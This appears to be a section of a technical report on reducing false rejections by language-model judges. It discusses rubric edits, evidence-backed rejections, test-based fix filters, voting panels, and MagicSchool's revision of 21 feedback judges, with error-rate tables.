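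Chen and colleagues used d′, a measure from signal detection theory, to separate a judge's strictness from its ability. If the scores of good and bad candidates follow normal distributions with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. It can be estimated from T and F alone, and it doesn't change when the threshold moves. With unnamed reviews, the average false-rejection rate rose from 39% to 60% as the accounts grew longer, while d′ stayed between 2.2 and 2.7. The judges had therefore become stricter but no worse at telling good candidates from bad ones. These d′ values are rough because the judges missed so few errors.

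To reduce false rejections, a developer can label the evidence, remove the generator's account of its work, and tell the judge what to do when the evidence doesn't address the question. Chen and colleagues directly tested only the first as a fix. Referring the judge's less confident rejections to a person would not have helped with Qwen, because its average stated confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

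### Removing unstated requirements

Jin and Chen found that judges sometimes reject programs for breaking requirements that the task doesn't contain. These extra requirements can come from the rubric. A developer can check each requirement in the rubric against the task and delete any that have no basis in it. Where the task is vague, the rubric should specify what is acceptable, for example which dialects of a programming language are allowed.

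Briefly telling the judge what to look for can also help. Lail added one sentence to a general rubric, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. GPT-5.4 then picked the best of four answers 3.0 percentage points more often. Showing it a scored example did not reliably help. The experiment measured ranking, so it doesn't show whether false rejections fell.

Checklists cause false rejections when any single item can fail a candidate, because small error rates add up across the items, as they do across the steps of a plan. Rohlfs and colleagues found this problem in a MagicSchool rubric for excessive praise of students. One of its four triggers was three or more phrases of praise close together. The judge flagged warm feedback even when it included specific corrections.

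Under the new rubric, a response fails only if it meets four conditions together:

1. The judge can quote the failure.
2. The failure is unambiguous on a careful first reading.
3. The failure dominates the response.
4. The failure belongs to one of the four original categories.

A response now fails for repeated praise only if it contains at least five praise phrases and the praise visibly crowds out teaching. Previously, three phrases were enough.

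Some of these edits change the definition of a good candidate. For example, if the judge rejects a response only when a failure dominates it, a long, useful answer with one bad sentence passes. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable and, if it is, label the test candidates by the new definition. Other edits, such as deleting a requirement that the task never contained, bring the judge closer to the existing ground truth.

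### Testing the judge on valid alternatives

A judge may reject a good answer because it differs from the kind it learned to recognize. The judges in *SLMJury* sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. An ordinary test set may contain too few such solutions to reveal the problem.

The developer can build a separate set of correct candidates that differ in method, notation, order or format. Tests or human review should confirm that they are correct, so that every rejection is a false one. If the judge accepts 30 out of 30 such candidates, its false-rejection rate on candidates of this kind is probably below 10%. This rate doesn't estimate the rate on the whole pool, where unusual candidates are less common.

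Tests of the judge should pair each valid alternative with a version that contains one real mistake. Otherwise, a judge that accepts anything unusual would score perfectly. In a small audit in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, the judge had wrongly rejected two solutions that applied the same argument several times without restating it, but it had also accepted ten that left out an important step. Telling it to demand less explanation might correct the two false rejections but lead it to accept more incomplete solutions.

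### Demanding evidence for a rejection

The judges in Jin and Chen's study often rejected correct programs without giving an example of a failure. Jin and Chen suggest requiring a judge to cite the exact requirement the program breaks and give an input for which it produces the wrong output. The filter can then run the program on that input to check the complaint. Jin and Chen also suggest separating possible risks from confirmed violations.

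Proofs have no such test, but a second call can check the complaint. Nie and colleagues do this in the method whose results on competition problems appear in the first section:

1. A model splits the solution in two, and usually splits each half again.
2. It looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, with the full text always in view.
3. For each proposed error, a separate prompt asks whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution. The method repeats this check 16 times.
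4. The solution's score is the highest share of checks that confirmed any one error as serious. The filter rejects solutions whose score reaches the threshold.

Nie and colleagues tested both methods on solutions to research-level problems, allowing each to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. Voting on whole solutions caught 36% of the invalid ones. The new method caught 58%, and 62% after training the model that checks the errors. It also did better when both methods had the same amount of computation. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions they tested on, so results on new solutions may be somewhat worse.

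Searching harder for errors also creates more chances for a false rejection, so the second stage needs a very low rate of false confirmations.

Separating serious errors from minor ones can also reduce false rejections. When Nie and colleagues ran the method on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, it found mistakes in all of them, and experts confirmed the mistakes. A filter that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have discarded all 11, even though their main conclusions still held after corrections.

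### Running the judge's proposed fix

Jin and Chen propose a filter for judges that reject a program and then write a corrected version. The filter runs the original and corrected programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original program | Judge's fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes, with the same outputs | accept the original |
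| passes | fails | accept the original |
| fails | passes | keep the rejection |
| fails the extra tests | fails the extra tests | go back to the benchmark's tests and ask the judge again, up to twice |

If the last case remains unresolved, the rejection stands. Running both the original program and the fix avoids the mistake of Farrag's coding agent, which usually ran only its own fix. If the original works as well as the fix, the judge's complaint was probably groundless.

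The table gives the average error rates of the five judges when the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

| Benchmark | False rejections before | False rejections after | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its false-acceptance rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. The filter can only turn rejections into acceptances, so some rise in false acceptances is expected. But Gemini's false acceptances fell slightly on two benchmarks, which the filter can't explain, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

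Much of the improvement probably comes from the tests rather than the fix. The filter uses the same benchmark tests that help establish which programs are correct. A developer with good tests could run them on the original program without asking a judge. Comparing the filter with the tests alone would show what the fix adds. The MBPP results are the least certain because Farrag found that the released tests for those programs never ran.

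If the tests miss a bug, the filter may accept a program that the judge had rightly rejected. A correct program can also fail and stay rejected if GPT-4o writes a test that is stricter than the task requires.

### When the tests repeat the judge's mistake

Generated tests are poor evidence if they rest on the same misunderstanding as the judge's verdict. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect by adding one misleading sentence, such as a claim that a list is sorted, to programming tasks without changing the real requirements or the hidden tests. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and it also wrote the tests that the system used to choose one of them.

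The false claim affected the tests as well as the programs. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of tests containing an input that contradicted the claim fell by 18.9 percentage points. On one benchmark, the system chose a correct program for 72.0% of tasks, down from 85.8%, although the 64 programs still included a correct one for 84.0% of tasks. A true but irrelevant sentence had little effect on the tests, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

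In one task, the chosen program treated every number after the first even number in a list as even. The generated tests contained no list with an odd number after an even one, so they could not distinguish this program from a correct one that was also available.

More tests from the same source barely helped. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they raised the share of correct choices from 77.0% to 78.0%. A separate check of each program's robustness, which did not rely on the false claim, raised that share by up to 5.4 points, or about eight tasks.

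He and colleagues measured which program the system chose, not how often it rejected correct programs. But the same mistake could defeat Jin and Chen's filter. If the judge and the test writer misread a requirement in the same way, the correct program fails the tests, the judge's wrong "fix" passes, and the correct program stays rejected. To reduce this risk, a developer can have another model or a person write the tests from the original requirements, without seeing the judge's complaint.

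### Panels of judges

A panel can reduce false rejections by rejecting a candidate only when several judges agree. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates and catches 90% of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for rejecting | Good candidates rejected | Bad candidates caught |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any of the three rejects | 27.1% | 99.9% |
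| At least two reject | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three reject | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Rejecting a candidate only when all three judgments reject it nearly eliminates false rejections, but the filter then accepts 27% of bad candidates instead of 10%. A majority vote lowers both error rates compared with a single judgment.

These effects are weaker when judges make the same errors. Suppose each judge has the same error rates as before, but half of its errors come from candidates that mislead all three judges. Requiring a unanimous vote to reject then lowers the false rejection rate only to 5%, and the panel catches 81% of bad candidates. Detection falls less because judges that make the same mistakes also tend to catch the same faults. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

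Even a majority vote can lower precision when errors are shared. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of good and bad candidates that a single call accepts, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. Filtering multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by T/F, so the majority lowers precision when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Voting lowers precision when it raises the acceptance rate of bad candidates by a larger factor than that of good ones. This can happen when most judges make the same mistake. If 60% of judges would accept a certain wrong answer, a majority of nine randomly chosen judges accepts it 73% of the time, compared with 27% of the time if only 40% would accept it.

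Iyengar, who derived this condition, found that it held for the nine-call vote on the MATH-500 competition problems. The vote multiplied F by 1.052 and T by only 1.026. When the system returned a random accepted answer, the vote changed its success rate by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates.

On the science questions in GPQA, a judge using nine calls accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. But extra calls also use computation that could produce more candidates, so the best number of calls depended on the budget. When a judge call used as much computation as a new answer, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best plan, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it.

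### Votes and corrections for lenient judges

The best voting rule depends on which error the judges tend to make. The 14 judges of student feedback in Jain and colleagues' study were too lenient, so a rule that made rejection harder would have let through more invalid comments. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

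The veto gave better estimates of how often each generator's comments were valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the formatting was repaired. It works much less well as a filter. Since only 7.5% of the comments were invalid, the veto would discard about 42 valid comments and 23 invalid ones from every 1,000. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch them.

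Jain and colleagues also used regression to correct the estimates. For each pair of generator and judge, the expected share of accepted comments is pT + (1 − p)F, the formula from the first section. The regression finds the p for each generator and the T and F for each judge that best fit all the observed acceptance rates. Human labels for some generators keep the estimates from merely reflecting the judges' leniency.

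Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one generator made the method about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Only six generators had labels, so the 1.2-point figure averages tests on one generator at a time and may not be directly comparable with the veto's largest error across six.

The regression corrects the estimated share of good candidates in a pool but not the verdict on any particular candidate, so it can't recover good candidates that a judge rejected. It also assumes that each judge has the same T and F for every generator, which Fiedler's exam data contradicted.

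### MagicSchool's 21 judges

MagicSchool combined several of these fixes. Its judges check past responses for failures such as factual errors, excessive praise and mishandled signs of distress, and send the ones they flag to analysts. A false rejection here is an acceptable response that gets flagged. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

The analysts were receiving too many false flags. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations, it did not confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues then revised 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure. They made three changes, in different combinations:

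- **Panels.** Most judges now make between three and five calls to the same model, and flag a response only if every call fails it. The calls stop at the first pass, so a sound response usually costs little more than one call. Split cases go to a separate list with a lower priority.
- **Models.** The team chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often best on tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure.
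- **Rubrics.** Ten rubrics now require the failure to be unambiguous, six require it to dominate the response, and eleven ask about the response as a whole instead of letting one item on a checklist fail it.

The team tested each version on two artificial datasets. One had 2,482 responses to difficult requests, most of them acceptable. The other had 570 responses with egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The team would deploy a judge of the most serious failures only if it caught all of its egregious cases. The table shows five of the 21 judges.

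| Failure | Flagged before | Flagged after | Egregious cases caught before | Egregious cases caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow answers | 54.7% | 0.12% | 96.5% | 100% |
| AI-style writing | 43.7% | 0.04% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak arguments | 15.3% | 0.04% | 100% | 100% |
| Student safety | 1.4% | 0.24% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematical errors | 0.3% | 0.40% | 73.3% | 100% |

Across all 21 judges, flags on the first dataset fell from 4,002 to 88. Confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43, while false flags fell 99%, from 3,978 to 45. The share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The revised judges caught all 570 egregious cases, and eight of the judges caught more than before. This was possible because the team had also made some rubrics stricter about the failures it most wanted to catch.

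The new rubrics seem to have helped most, although the team did not test each change separately. Five of the final judges use only one call, including the reading-level judge, whose flags fell from 11.3% to zero. With the old rubric, moving from one call to three cut flags by only about 40% for three judges of serious failures. If the errors had been independent from call to call, nearly all the false flags would have disappeared, so most of them must have come from mistakes that the model repeated.

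### What the MagicSchool tests cannot show

The egregious cases include only failures that are easy to recognise. The team dropped borderline cases and kept a case only if several language models agreed it was a failure. Softer rubrics and unanimous panels are most likely to miss moderate or ambiguous failures, which this dataset leaves out. Even for obvious failures, a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, and a perfect score on 79 cases is compatible with a rate as low as 95.4%.

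The larger dataset can't fill this gap because the team checked only the responses that the judges flagged. Nobody knows how many failures the revised judges missed, but they found at least 19 more confirmed failures than the old judges did. The old judges must therefore have missed some, unless the difference came from how the team checked the flags. The team used fixed rules and human review for the old flags but reviewed all the new ones by hand.

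Rohlfs and colleagues also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 responses they used to report the results, so the improvement may be smaller on new responses. The results leave out five judges that checked whether a response followed its instructions. Those judges still flagged between 2% and 21% of responses after similar changes, and the team did not deploy them.

The tests did prevent some harmful repairs. The team rejected one softer safety rubric because it passed a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored a clear sign of distress in the same message. Requiring every call to agree is easier to justify for an analysts' queue than for live moderation, where a missed failure may reach a student immediately.

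### Measuring both errors after each repair

After each repair, the developer should run the old and new filters on the same labelled candidates, none of which were used in the repair, and count the verdicts that changed. Changing one thing at a time shows which repair helped.

Suppose a test uses 200 good and 200 bad candidates. The new filter accepts 20 good candidates that the old one rejected, and rejects 4 that the old one accepted. It also accepts 6 bad candidates that the old one rejected, and rejects 1 that the old one accepted. False rejections have fallen by 8 percentage points, and a split of 20 to 4 is very unlikely to be due to chance. False acceptances have risen by 2.5 points, but a split of 6 to 1 could easily be due to chance. The developer needs to test more bad candidates before concluding that the change is safe.

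If a repair lowers the false-rejection rate by x and raises F by y, it reduces the total cost when

p × x × c_R > (1 − p) × y × c_A

where p is the share of good candidates, and c_R and c_A are the costs of a false rejection and a false acceptance. On HumanEval, Jin and Chen's filter lowered false rejections by 38.5 points and raised false acceptances by about 0.9. If half of the programs are good, it is worth using unless a false acceptance is more than about 42 times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 5% are good, that limit falls to about 2.2.

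The developer should then choose the threshold again, since a new rubric or new context can shift all the scores. The developer should also recheck the threshold when the judge's model changes. At MagicSchool, a provider's upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products' answers had not become less accurate.
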